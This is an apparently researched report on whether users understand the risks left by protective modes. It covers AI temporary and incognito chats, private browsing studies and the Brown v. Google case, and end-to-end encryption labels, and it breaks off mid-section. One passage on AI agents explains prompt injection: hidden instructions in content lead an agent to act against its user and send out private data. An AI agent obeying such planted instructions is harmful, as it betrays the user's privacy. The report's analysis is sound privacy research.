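# Do users understand the risk that AI safety and privacy modes leave?

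## What a protective mode covers and what it leaves exposed

A protective mode is a setting or session type that a company offers to reduce a privacy, security or safety risk. The private window in a web browser is an old example. AI products now have several, including temporary chat and Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, Incognito Chat from Meta, and parental controls for teenagers' accounts. Each reduces some risks and leaves others unchanged. Researchers have studied for years whether users of browsers and messaging apps know which risks these modes reduce and which remain. The question is newer for AI products, and there is less evidence about them.

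A mode's residual risk is the risk that remains while the mode is on and working as designed. The term comes from security engineering. The *residual risk* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the portion of risk left after security measures are in place. Some risk always remains, so residual risk is not itself a defect, but it becomes a problem when users don't know about it. Their main way of finding out is the scope statement, the vendor's own text on what a mode does and doesn't protect against.

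OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, describes the mode's scope fairly thoroughly, and users could infer very little of it from the word "temporary". OpenAI states that a temporary chat stays out of the user's history and is not used to improve its models while it remains temporary. The page also says that OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and that the chat can draw on what ChatGPT already remembers about the user unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message. Some custom versions of ChatGPT pass data to outside companies, which may keep it for longer than 30 days under their own privacy policies. Eligible business customers can also retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through the Compliance API.

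### Protection against whom

A measure that protects well against one person can be useless against another. The first two questions in *Your Security Plan*, a guide for ordinary users from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), are what the reader wants to protect and from whom. Its examples of possible adversaries include a boss, the police, a former partner and a hacker on a public network. It also includes people the reader would otherwise trust, who may do damage through carelessness.

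A user of an AI chat might need protection from roughly these parties: another user of the same device, the provider, the provider's advertising and analytics partners, an employer, a court, and an attacker. The model's own errors are not a party, but they belong on the list because a user could easily suppose that a mode with a protective name addresses them.

Suppose an invented app has a mode called Private Chat. With the mode on, the app keeps the conversation out of the visible history and loads no outside trackers. The provider does not train on the text, and it deletes its copy after 30 days. Compared with an ordinary chat in the same app, the result looks like this:

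| Who or what the user might worry about | With Private Chat on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another user of the device | Blocked | The conversation leaves no entry in the history |
| The provider | Reduced | Its servers still process every message and hold a copy for 30 days, but the company does not train on it |
| Advertising and analytics partners | Blocked | The app loads no outside trackers in this mode |
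| An employer | Unchanged | On a work account, the administrator can still export the conversation |
| A court | Reduced | An order can reach any copy that still exists |
| An attacker | Reduced | A stolen password opens fewer old conversations, but hidden instructions in a pasted document work as before |
| The model's own errors | Unchanged | The same model writes the answers |

"Reduced" is the hardest entry for a user to act on, because the size of the reduction depends on the circumstances. If a copy lasts 30 days, the user is well protected from a divorce lawyer who seeks it two years later, but hardly at all from one who gets a court order this week. The copy may also last longer than 30 days. When a user deletes a saved chat, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives 30 days as the normal limit for permanent deletion, with an exception for security or legal obligations.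 People seem surprised that courts can obtain chatbot conversations at all. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support, points out that lawyers can subpoena these conversations and that the confidentiality rules for licensed clinicians do not cover them. Some participants had used temporary chat modes to keep such conversations private. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) gave general readers the same warning.

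The provider's row has a similar problem, since "the provider" can mean a server, a safety team or a contractor. In a proposed class action covered in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were. They say people at outside companies review millions of conversations. If that is true, a single cell in this row can hide the fact that people outside OpenAI read users' chats.

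A user who sees only a button marked "Private Chat", without the table, has to fill in all seven rows from a name that doesn't specify whom the chat is private from. The easy reading is "from everyone", which puts "blocked" in every row and gets five of the seven wrong. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of people who discuss their mental health with chatbots, cites earlier work by Martin in which people projected their own privacy expectations onto privacy notices. If people do that with a full notice, a one-word label gives them even more room to do it. This happened with browsers, where participants in a 2018 experiment thought private browsing stopped viruses and tracking. A name like "Unsaved Chat" would answer one row correctly and leave the other six open, though it would probably sell the feature less well.

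What users think a protective mode leaves exposed depends on their mental model, or how they believe the system works. Someone who thinks of a chat as a phone call will assume it is gone when it ends and won't consider that a copy may be kept for 30 days, while someone who thinks of it as email will expect copies in many places. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) identified eight mental models among home computer users, four about viruses and other malware and four about hackers. People used these models to choose security software and to justify ignoring expert advice.

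### Three ways to end up with the wrong table

A user can be wrong about what a mode covers for different reasons. The mode may not do what the vendor says. The vendor's text may be too vague for anyone to tell what the mode covers. Or the text may be accurate, but users misread it or never open it.

With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating devices can decrypt what is sent, so the service carrying a call cannot read it. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2020 that Zoom had advertised this protection since at least 2016 but provided a lower level of security, and Zoom settled the case.

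AI products have drawn similar accusations. A March 2026 class action against the AI search company Perplexity alleged that trackers gave Meta and Google access to users' conversations even in "Incognito" mode (The Decoder, *Perplexity AI sued over alleged data sharing with Meta and Google*). The plaintiff's lawyers dropped the case on May 1, before any court had ruled on the allegation, and could still refile it (PPC Land, *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain*, 2026). At the end of November, Perplexity faced another class action, over whether a toggle for access to browsing history in its Comet browser works (Chen, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, 2026).

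Someone has to inspect the software or take the company to court to settle disputes like these, because a survey of users can't. Residual risk is by definition what remains when the mode works, so a broken mode is a different problem.

Vague text is harder to check against what a mode does. Google long presented Chrome's Incognito mode as a way to browse privately, and in 2020 users brought a $5 billion class action alleging that it gave less privacy than Google said. Washington Examiner's *Google updates Chrome incognito terms to clarify privacy limits* reported that Google changed the wording after the settlement. The new text offers a way to "browse more privately", explains that other people who use the device won't see the activity, and adds that websites and the services they use, including Google, still collect data as before. The old phrase left most rows of the table open, and the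 new text fills in three of them: other users of the device, the websites, and Google itself. The plaintiffs argued that Incognito did not live up to Google's claims, while Google responded largely by making the claims more exact, so the same wording can be described as a broken promise or a vague one.

Some disclosures are published but do not reach the user. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued that these documents expressly tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. If they do, that may be enough in law, but it is poor evidence of what the plaintiff believed when she typed. Research on chatbot users gives some reason to expect a gap between what such documents say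 and what users believe. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a survey by Malki and colleagues in which few people used the available privacy controls, and many misunderstood what deleting data or opting out of model training would do.

Vague text and unread text are the failures that research on users can measure, and they need different remedies. A vendor can rewrite vague text, but if nobody opens a clear page, the vendor needs to move it or perhaps give the button a better name.

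### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust in a protective mode means believing the mode protects against a risk that it leaves in place, or acting on that belief. Undertrust means believing the mode does not protect against a risk that it does block. Both terms come from older research on automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, relied on a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

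People usually misuse a chat mode by disclosing too much. A user who thinks a court can't obtain a temporary chat may type something they would never have put in an email, and they can't take it back. Undertrust is less visible because nobody notices when a protection goes unused. A person who assumes the feature is for show will hold the conversation in an ordinary chat, where a partner can find it in the history. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) makes the general point that undertrust deprives people of the benefits of trustworthy systems and can itself cause harm.

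Making users more suspicious is therefore not a solution. A loud warning might correct the court's row but make the row for other users of the device wrong. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibrating trust to what a system can do rather than simply raising it. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar goal for explanations of security hardware, which should convey the guarantees without overpromising or being so pessimistic that people stay away.

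Lee and See also describe functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust tracks the particular functions and modes of a system instead of the system as a whole. A user with low functional specificity has one level of trust and applies it to all seven rows. If that level is high, they trust the mode too much against courts and employers, and if it is low, they trust it too little against a nosy flatmate. A test of understanding therefore has to score the parties separately, because a single rating of how private the mode is would miss this pattern. People do mix right and wrong answers in practice. *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (Herbert, Becker and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work by Story and colleagues on VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through another computer. Participants correctly stated that a VPN masks their internet address,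 but more than half also thought that it keeps hackers out of their devices.

A wrong belief does not always lead to a wrong action. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and workload, time pressure and self-confidence affect whether trust leads to reliance. A user may be wrong about who can read a temporary chat but never type anything sensitive into it.

### What carries over from browsers and messengers

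Private browsing, end-to-end encryption labels and the browser padlock resemble AI modes in that vendors attached a short name or icon to a real but limited protection. Users had no practical way to check its scope, so they had to infer it from the name, the vendor's text and their existing mental models. Because these products are older than AI modes, researchers have had time to test many users, and vendors have had time to try new wording and, in one case, abandon the symbol.

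The analogy is weakest in the provider's row, because a messaging service can carry a message it cannot read, while an AI model normally needs readable text to answer a question. Unless the model runs on the user's own device, protection against the provider therefore depends on promises about retention (how long the company keeps a copy) and training, or on special hardware such as a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer designed so that even the operator cannot see the data processed there. McCall and colleagues note that these environments are hidden from users, who see no padlock. Users may not be thinking about where processing happens anyway. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that the difference between local and cloud processing seemed to lie outside participants' mental models.

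A chatbot replies to what users type, which may make it more obvious to them than it was with a browser that something at the other end has read it. Or the conversational form may make them forget the company behind the chatbot. The browser studies can't show which of these happens.

Memory is another difference between browsers and chatbots. Chatbots increasingly store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations, but according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), most users assume that what they disclose stays within one session. The worry with browsers was mostly about what a session left behind, but chatbot users also need to know what information from earlier conversations the chatbot can still use in a protective mode.

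An AI agent can also act on its own initiative, which a private browser window cannot. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, in October 2026. An agent with access to a mailbox might send an email unprompted, and an attacker can try to cause this by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the AI reads so that it acts against its user. The result may be data exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. Keeping a chat out of the history does not prevent this. For an agent, the entries in the table also depend on which accounts the user has connected and what the agent has permission to do there. Two people using the same mode can therefore face quite different residual risks, and no vendor can write one short scope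 statement that is complete for both.

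## Private browsing: what users think it hides

All major web browsers have a private browsing mode. Chrome calls it Incognito, Edge calls it InPrivate, and Firefox and Safari call it Private Browsing. The mode is designed only to keep the browser from leaving a record of the session on the user's device.

When someone opens a private window, most browsers start with an empty store of cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning visitor. Websites can set new cookies while the window is open. When the user ends the session, the browser deletes those cookies, the browsing history and anything the user typed into forms. Bookmarks and downloaded files usually stay. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (Abu-Salma and Livshits, 2020) defines the goal as ensuring that a person who takes control of the device after the session finds no evidence of which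 websites the user visited. This goal does not cover monitoring during the session, so a spouse who installed spyware beforehand can watch all of it.

Private browsing changes very little outside the device. The internet provider still carries every request, as does an employer's network if the user is on it. Websites still receive the user's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and shows its rough location. If the user signs in to an account, the company that runs it can record what they do there. Deleting cookies makes it harder to link one session to the next, but a website can also recognize a device by its "fingerprint", a combination of details such as screen resolution, fonts and time zone. i24NEWS's *Browsing the Internet in anonymous mode?* (2026) cites an estimate from unnamed studies that this combination is unique for about 83% of devices.

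### What people believed after reading the browser's own text

A new private window opens with the browser's scope statement, a page of text about the mode. *Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested how well these texts work. The researchers recruited 460 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each of them one of 13 texts. Twelve came word for word from the desktop and mobile versions of six browsers, including a Chrome text that Google had just replaced. The researchers wrote the thirteenth as a control, a meaninglessly vague statement that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe as you browse the Internet". All 13 texts used the name of an invented browser, Onyx, so that participants' feelings about real companies would not affect their answers.

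Participants then worked through 20 scenarios about a man named Brian who had just installed Onyx. In one, Brian puts two items in an online shopping cart, then closes and reopens the browser, and participants had to decide whether the items would still be there. For 16 of the scenarios, they answered once for ordinary mode and once for private mode. The other four asked them to compare the two modes directly. The paired answers are the study's most useful feature because they separate people who misunderstand private mode from people who misunderstand browsing in general.

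The table gives the share of all participants who answered wrongly, whichever text they had read.

| Wrong belief about private mode | Wrong about ordinary mode | Wrong about private mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Too much trust** | | |
| Google cannot link searches to a user who is logged in | 1.5% | 56.3% |
| New bookmarks disappear | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| Websites cannot estimate the user's location | 5.2% | 40.2% |
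| An employer cannot track browsing on its network | 1.1% | 37.0% |
| The mode gives better protection from viruses | (comparison) | 27.1% |
| Websites cannot see the IP address | 0.7% | 25.2% |
| The government cannot track browsing | 4.1% | 22.6% |
| The internet provider cannot track browsing | 3.0% | 22.0% |
| **Too little trust** | | |
| A downloaded file still appears in the browser's download list | 1.3% | 51.7% |
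| The share of targeted ads is no lower | (comparison) | 30.9% |
| Google can link searches across sessions even when the user is not logged in | 20.2% | 30.0% |

The bookmark figure is unreliable because a typo in the survey led some participants to think the question was about a different browser. The last row is also debatable because a determined company could link such searches by fingerprinting.

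More than half of the participants got the question about logged-in searches wrong. When Wu and colleagues asked why, 144 participants explained that private mode does not save search history. The browser on the user's computer doesn't save it, but Google's servers do. Another 77 thought that private mode would remove the record afterwards. One woman had tested her theory at home by searching for something in a private window. When the browser did not suggest it to her later, she concluded that Google had no record of it.

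Her mistake fits a wider pattern. Around 90% or more of participants knew that private mode leaves downloaded files in place, keeps visits out of the history menu and does not store photos for later sessions, all of which a user can check on the screen or in a folder. Participants did much worse on what happens at the other end of the connection, which an ordinary user cannot see.

### Which texts helped, and by how much

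To compare the texts, Wu and colleagues counted correct answers on the 14 scenarios where the answer did not depend on the browser or the circumstances. People who read the vague control text got 10.4 right on average. Only two real texts did significantly better, both from the desktop version of Chrome. People who read the text then in use averaged 11.1, and those who read the one it had replaced averaged 11.3. After adjusting for age, gender, technical background and browsing habits, the researchers estimated that each text added about one correct answer. Since the control group got 3.6 wrong on average, the best texts removed between a fifth and a third of the errors.

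Readers of three mobile texts scored lower than the control group, though not significantly. Readers of Brave's text averaged 10.1, and readers of Firefox's and Opera's averaged 9.9. The paper's title comes from a heading in Opera's text, "your secrets are safe".

Chrome's lead could be due to chance. Each text had only about 35 readers, and differences as large as Chrome's would appear about 3% of the time by chance alone. With twelve texts tested, one such result would not be very surprising. Firefox's desktop text and Safari's mobile text also came close to the threshold for statistical significance. The study conditions made all the texts look more effective than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers told participants to read the page before going on and let them reopen it at any time. A browser's opening page usually gets far less attention.

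The averages also hide some large effects on particular questions. Of those who read the control, 40.5% thought private mode would hide their browsing from an employer. Among readers of Brave's desktop text, which warns that private tabs do not make the user invisible to an employer, the figure was 13.5%. The two Firefox texts make an even starker comparison:

| Readers who thought private mode would stop tracking by | Firefox desktop | Firefox mobile |
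|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | 5.9% | 37.1% |
| Employers | 17.1% | 45.7% |
| Governments | 8.6% | 42.9% |

The desktop text included a plain warning that employers and internet providers can still know which pages the user visits. The mobile text had no such warning and advertised "tracking protection". Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used this term to mean blocking some of the code that advertisers and analytics companies place on websites, but readers apparently took it to cover anyone who might track them.

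None of the 13 texts mentioned location, IP addresses, viruses or what happens when the user is signed in, and which text people had read made no significant difference to their answers on those topics. So a text corrects mostly the errors it addresses. The answers about governments are a partial exception, because no text mentioned governments, but people who had learned from Firefox's desktop page that an employer could watch them seem to have worked out that a government could too.

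Some explanations also led users to underestimate private mode's protections in new ways. Firefox's desktop text mentioned that the browser keeps downloads, and 77.1% of its readers wrongly expected the downloaded file to appear in the browser's list of downloads, compared with 32.4% of the control group. Readers of Chrome's text were less likely than the control group to realize that private mode reduces targeted advertising.

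### How people arrive at the wrong picture

Abu-Salma and Livshits interviewed 25 people in London in 2018, for about 90 minutes each, to find out why they misunderstood private browsing. Nineteen had used it, and 17 counted as technical based on their education, programming and whether others asked them for computer advice. Only three could correctly explain whom the mode protects against, and all three described themselves as security or privacy experts.

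When asked what "private browsing" meant, only five of the 25 participants thought of the browser mode. Others associated the phrase with encrypted connections, encrypted messaging, VPNs or logging in with a password, and one took it to mean browsing without catching a virus. One participant opened Incognito windows in coffee shops because she thought they encrypted her data on public Wi-Fi. Six tended to use a private window for malicious pages, and one of them said he would ignore the browser's warning and open the page there because it felt safer. All 19 who had used the mode did so while signed in to Google or YouTube, believing that Google would delete its record of their searches when they closed the window.

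The browser's own text caused one misconception. Twelve participants thought that the browser's maker could not learn what they did in private mode, and they pointed to the line saying that the browser "won't save" their information. The line is about files on the laptop, but most people think of Chrome and Google as more or less the same thing, so they read it as a promise from Google.

The interviewer also gave participants a quiz of seven statements, listed in full in an earlier version of the paper (Abu-Salma and Livshits, 2018). The statements include claims that private mode encrypts what the user sends, hides the user's identity from websites and hides browsing from a school or employer. Participants averaged 3.21 out of 7. If they only had to mark each statement true or false, random guessing would average 3.5. After a 15-minute tutorial, they took the same quiz with the questions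 reordered and averaged 6.31.

Participants then critiqued the texts from Brave, Chrome and Firefox and designed their own. Most used bullet points. They wanted the page to begin with what the mode protects against, and 17 wanted it to list every kind of attacker who could get around the protection. Nine wanted details about cookies and temporary files further down and 13 wanted them hidden, which makes sense given that 21 of the 25 had been unable to explain those terms. Nineteen could not tell from the existing texts whether they had to close the tab, the window or the whole browser for the data to be deleted. Many also objected to Chrome's warning that activity "might still be visible" to websites and employers, because "might" suggests that it could be hidden from them.

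The participants had just had a lesson on the subject when they made these designs, so the designs show what informed users wish the page had told them. Abu-Salma and Livshits left it to future work to test whether newcomers would learn more from the new pages. All the participants agreed that the name "private browsing" was misleading, but their suggested replacements included "insecure", "everything but private" and "useless", which companies are unlikely to adopt.

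### What people do in private windows

Wrong answers in a survey may not matter much if people never rely on them. *Away From Prying Eyes* (Habib, Colnago and colleagues, 2018) measured actual use of private browsing with logs from the home computers of 451 people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their browsing. The logs ran from October 2014 to December 2017 and covered Chrome and Firefox on Windows. About 41% of participants opened a private window at least once, but private browsing occurred in only 4% of all sessions. People typically switched to it for a particular task and then went back to an ordinary window.

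The most common specific task was logging in to a service, which happened in 38% of private sessions, compared with 24% for viewing adult content, the stereotypical use. So people often use private mode while logged in to an account whose provider knows who they are. Participants in the 2018 experiment understood this situation worst. Logging in isn't always a mistake, though. Some people in the study wanted to use a second account without logging out of the first, or to avoid leaving a password on the computer, and private mode is good for both.

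Other uses of private browsing were based on false beliefs. Habib and colleagues surveyed 227 members of the monitored panel and 305 workers on Mechanical Turk. Among those who shopped in private windows, 20% of the panel members and 24% of the workers thought the mode protected their credit card or other private information. Some people used private windows to visit social media at work and assumed that their employer could not see it. In both groups, 39% wrongly believed that the mode let them browse anonymously.

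People who had used the mode got one or two more of the 14 technical questions right than people who had not. Non-users were less likely to know that internet providers can still see which sites a person visits (38% of non-users on Mechanical Turk got this right, against 66% of users). But they were more likely to agree, correctly, that the mode blocks some tracking by advertisers (85% of non-users, against 62% of users). One explanation is that non-users assumed the mode offered most of the protections one might hope for, so they were right about the ones it does offer. This would be a case of what Lee and See call low functional specificity. The evidence is thin, since fewer than 30 of the Mechanical Turk workers had never used private browsing.

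Habib and colleagues also compared what 21 people reported doing in private windows over the past month with the software's logs. On average, the logs matched only 40% of the reports for a given activity. Some of the missing activity probably took place on phones or other people's computers. All nine people whose logs showed visits to adult sites in private mode had reported them, so embarrassment apparently didn't explain the mismatch.

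Most participants used private browsing to hide their activity from others who might use the same computer, and Habib and colleagues concluded that it does reduce their concern about this.

### Brown v. Google and the new Incognito text

Bloomberg's *Google Agrees to Delete Web Browsing Data as it Settles ‘Incognito’ Lawsuit* (2024) summarizes the complaint in *Brown v. Google*, a 2020 class action over Incognito. Many websites use Google's advertising and analytics tools, and the complaint alleged that these tools sent data to Google even when the visitor was using Incognito. A careful reader of Chrome's text knew that a news site could see the visit, but nothing in the text indicated that Google might also learn of it through code on the site's pages.

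According to CPO Magazine, Google argued that it had promised only that the browser would not save the activity on the device, not that users would be invisible or that data would not reach its servers. In 2021 a federal judge ruled that Google had not adequately notified users, and the case continued. Google agreed to settle in December 2023, and the two sides filed the terms on April 1, 2024.

The settlement required Google to rewrite its disclosures and delete billions of records. Liedtke (2024) reported in *Google will get rid of billions of files as part of settlement* that the records came from more than 136 million people in the United States. Google also had to let Incognito users block third-party cookies (those set by companies other than the site itself) by default, according to Daily Journal's *Google and plaintiffs reach multibillion-dollar settlement over incognito mode data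 tracking* (2024). The users in the class received no money, which Google stressed in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024). Google called the suit meritless, and its spokesman told reporters that the company never associates data with users in Incognito mode (AARP).

In a 2019 message included in the case documents, Google's chief marketing officer told its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company should make Incognito "truly private" because the word "private" gave a false impression. i24NEWS, which reported the message, also says Google kept the name and icon to protect its advertising revenue, but it cites no document for that motive.

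The new wording appeared before the parties had filed the terms. Malwarebytes' *Google changes wording for Incognito browsing in Chrome* (2024) reported in January 2024 that users had spotted it in Chrome Canary, a test version of the browser. Together with the two Chrome texts from the 2018 experiment, it makes three versions:

| Chrome's Incognito text | What it promises | What it warns about |
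|---|---|---|
| Version 59 (replaced in 2017) | Pages will not stay in the browser's history, cookie store or search history | "However, you aren't invisible": employers, internet providers and websites can see the browsing |
| Version 60 (2017) | "Now you can browse privately", and other people who use the device won't see the activity | Activity "might still be visible" to websites, an employer or school, and the internet provider |
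| 2024 wording | The user can "browse more privately", and other people who use the device won't see the activity | Adds that websites and the services they use, including Google, collect data as before |

It's FOSS noted the change from "private" to "more private", which promises only more privacy than an ordinary window gives. The mention of Google may matter more. Half of the London interviewees had thought that the browser's maker could not see them, and if the 2018 results are a guide, the beliefs that readers correct are mainly about the parties a text lists. The new sentence may do less to correct the belief about logged-in searches. Popular Science's *Google clarifies Chrome’s ‘Incognito Mode’ isn’t as private as you might think* notes that Google may still save the activity of someone who signs in to Gmail in an Incognito window. A reader would have to infer that from a sentence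 about websites and the services they use.

The settlement required Google to make the disclosure clearer, but no published study appears to have tested whether users understand the 2024 wording better.

### The name, the text, or how the web works

The errors have at least three possible sources, and the studies allow a rough estimate for two of them.

Ignorance of tracking explains little of users' misunderstanding of private mode. In the 2018 experiment, only 1.1% of participants thought an employer could not track browsing in ordinary mode, but 37.0% thought so for private mode. Not knowing where records are kept does seem to matter a great deal. Someone who doesn't realize that Google keeps its own copy of a search will naturally think that deleting the browser's copy is enough. General technical skill doesn't reliably supply this knowledge. In the experiment, a technical background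 was associated with about half an additional correct answer, which was not statistically significant, and most of the London interviewees who failed to explain the mode's purpose were classed as technical.

The explanatory text accounts for a modest share of users' errors about private browsing. Compared with a vague promise, good text removed between a fifth and a third of the errors. When it addressed employers directly, it removed about two-thirds of the errors about them. Bad text can add errors, as the phrases "tracking protection" and "won't save" did.

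The share of misunderstanding that comes from the name is the hardest to estimate, because none of the three studies varied the name while keeping the text the same. Even the control text in the experiment used both "private" and "incognito". The best evidence is in the explanations of participants who inferred technical facts from the name. One reasoned that letting a site collect the IP address "would defeat the purpose of privacy", and another that internet providers could not be recording anything because this would violate privacy. IDM's *Private browsing* suggests that the myths may be hard to dispel unless browser makers change the name. This is a reason to look closely at the AI chats that have since adopted the word "incognito".

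Still, the participants' beliefs had other sources. About 80% of them already used private browsing on a desktop computer, and some of what they had heard about it was wrong. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once recommended Incognito mode to anyone who did not want federal and state authorities to track them. Wu and colleagues quote this advice to show how widely the misconception has spread.

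The London tutorial is the strongest evidence against attributing most of users' errors to the name "private". It removed about four-fifths of the errors on the quiz, even though the mode's name stayed the same. Only 25 people took part, and the quiz came right after the lesson, so the gain may have faded. But the result suggests that people rely on the name when they know little else about the mode, and stop relying on it fairly easily once someone explains where the records are. A researcher spent 15 minutes explaining this to each person, whereas a browser has only one page to do it, which most users will skip.

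## End-to-end encryption labels: doubt and overconfidence

When users misunderstand private browsing, they usually overestimate how much it protects them. Messaging apps can offer stronger protection through end-to-end encryption, but many of their users don't believe it works.

WhatsApp and Signal encrypt every chat end to end, and only the phones in the conversation hold the keys. The label "end-to-end encrypted" therefore means that employees of the company that carries the messages can't read them, and neither can a hacker who breaks into its servers. The company also can't give a government readable messages, even if ordered to.

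### What remains at the two ends

End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between phones, so much of the remaining risk is on the phones themselves. Anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can read the chats on it, and so can malware. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) lists infected devices, faulty software and users who fail to keep their keys secret among the things that can undo the protection. Backups are another risk, because an app may copy its chats to a cloud service in a form the service can read.

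The recipient can show the conversation to anyone, including the company. When someone reports an account, WhatsApp forwards the last five messages of the conversation to moderators (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?*), and Facebook Messenger forwards 30. This doesn't break the promise of end-to-end encryption, since a participant chose to share the messages, but the other person had no say.

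The company may also know who wrote to whom and when. Encrypting the content does not hide these records, which are called metadata. In a survey by Proton, roughly a third of British respondents did not know that WhatsApp collects metadata or that Meta, its owner, shares it with authorities on request. Proton sells encrypted email, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

Protesters in Hong Kong faced a concrete risk at the ends of their chats, because an arrested member's phone could expose everyone's messages. In *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the protests that began in 2019. Their groups had worked out ways to limit the damage from an arrest. They mostly used Telegram and relied on its security, although Telegram offers end-to-end encryption only as an option in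 two-person chats, so the groups in which they organized did not have it. However, a Telegram group's administrator could delete messages for all members, which WhatsApp and Signal did not allow at the time. A group that expects arrests might reasonably care more about that than about the encryption.

### Why people doubt the label

Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools*, surveyed 125 people about an invented messenger with end-to-end encryption. The vast majority already used such tools, but three-quarters believed that unauthorized parties could access their encrypted communications, and half thought that SMS and landline calls were at least as secure.

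The answer about SMS is wrong, because SMS has no end-to-end encryption and the phone company can read the messages. The three-quarters figure is harder to interpret, because a respondent who was thinking of spyware or a stolen phone would have been right. Some of this apparent undertrust may therefore be good judgment.

Other research suggests that much of the doubt is about the encryption itself. Herbert and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which people thought that others, especially the service provider, could break the encryption. Some people also believe that anyone who knows the encryption algorithm can decrypt the messages. This is mistaken, because the secrecy of the messages depends on the keys, and designers usually publish their algorithms. In *In Encryption we don't Trust*, Dechand, Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) looked for changes in such beliefs by interviewing people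 before and after the big messengers introduced encryption for everyone. Later researchers cite this study and one other for the belief about algorithms.

Doubt about encryption puts people at risk if it leads them to send something sensitive by SMS when they have an encrypted app on the same phone. Abu-Salma and colleagues concluded that getting people to adopt encrypted tools may no longer be the main problem, and that the harder task is helping those who have them avoid less secure channels. They also worried that people who assume governments can already read their messages may see little to lose from a law that requires a "backdoor", a deliberate way around the encryption.

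### Uncertainty in twelve countries

The 12-country survey found less conviction in either direction. Herbert and colleagues put statements about eight security topics to 12,351 people, about 1,000 in each country, and asked them to rate each statement from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). Nine of the statements concerned encrypted messengers. Their wording shows which kind of error each one could reveal:

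| Statement, shortened | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| **A wrong answer shows too little trust** | |
| Nobody else can read the messages in transit | True |
| Even the service provider cannot read the messages | True |
| The developers can read the messages because they know how the encryption works | False |
| The encryption is not secure, because any encryption can be broken | False |
| Third parties can read the messages during transmission | False |
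| Messages sent over the internet are easier to read than SMS | False |
| **A wrong answer shows too much trust** | |
| Someone with access to the phone can read the messages | True |
| Nobody knows when and with whom the user communicates | False |
| **A wrong answer shows a mistake about the route** | |
| Messages go directly from one device to the other | False |

Herbert and colleagues report average ratings, not the share of people who agreed with each statement. They combined the ratings for each topic into a score, with higher numbers meaning more belief in misconceptions. Across all topics and countries, the average scores were between about 2.4 and 3.5, close to the neutral midpoint. None of the nine statements was among those they single out for clear agreement (an average above 4) or clear disagreement (below 2) in at least one country. They conclude that people are mostly unsure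 about these subjects and hold few firm misconceptions.

The encryption score has a weakness as a measure of overtrust. Six of the nine statements test whether people doubt the encryption, and only two test whether they expect too much of it, so a person who thought encryption hid everything from everyone would get most of the answers right. Answers to the nine statements were also less consistent with one another than those on any other topic. Herbert and colleagues suspect that the subject was too complex and unfamiliar for participants, but combining two opposite errors in one score could also have contributed.

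Neither education nor professional experience with computers made a significant difference to the encryption score. People who worried more about security scored slightly worse, which would make sense if the score mainly measures doubt. Country of residence was the best predictor. Chinese participants scored almost half a standard deviation higher than Germans, while the British and Italians scored slightly lower. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

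Participants held some beliefs about other tools much more firmly. Those in India agreed that websites using HTTPS, the encrypted connection behind the browser padlock, are trustworthy (average 4.05). Those in Germany and Saudi Arabia agreed that they had to log in to their bank in two steps "so that the connection is encrypted" (4.10 and 4.03), which confuses proving who they are with hiding what they send. Those in China thought public Wi-Fi makes it easy to infect a device with malware (4.09). No statement about VPNs or private browsing drew such clear agreement or disagreement in any country.

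Proton's American survey found both doubt and overconfidence about end-to-end encryption. More than a third of those who called it very important gave a wrong answer about who can access the messages, and some of them thought the app's provider or the government could. The survey also found that 41% of respondents believed Gmail offers end-to-end encryption, which Proton counts as wrong.

### Five short messages inside a chat app

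An app could try to correct both errors by telling people what encryption does as they use the app. Akgul, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating In-Workflow Messages for Improving Mental Models of End-to-End Encryption*, tested this idea in a survey and then in a working app.

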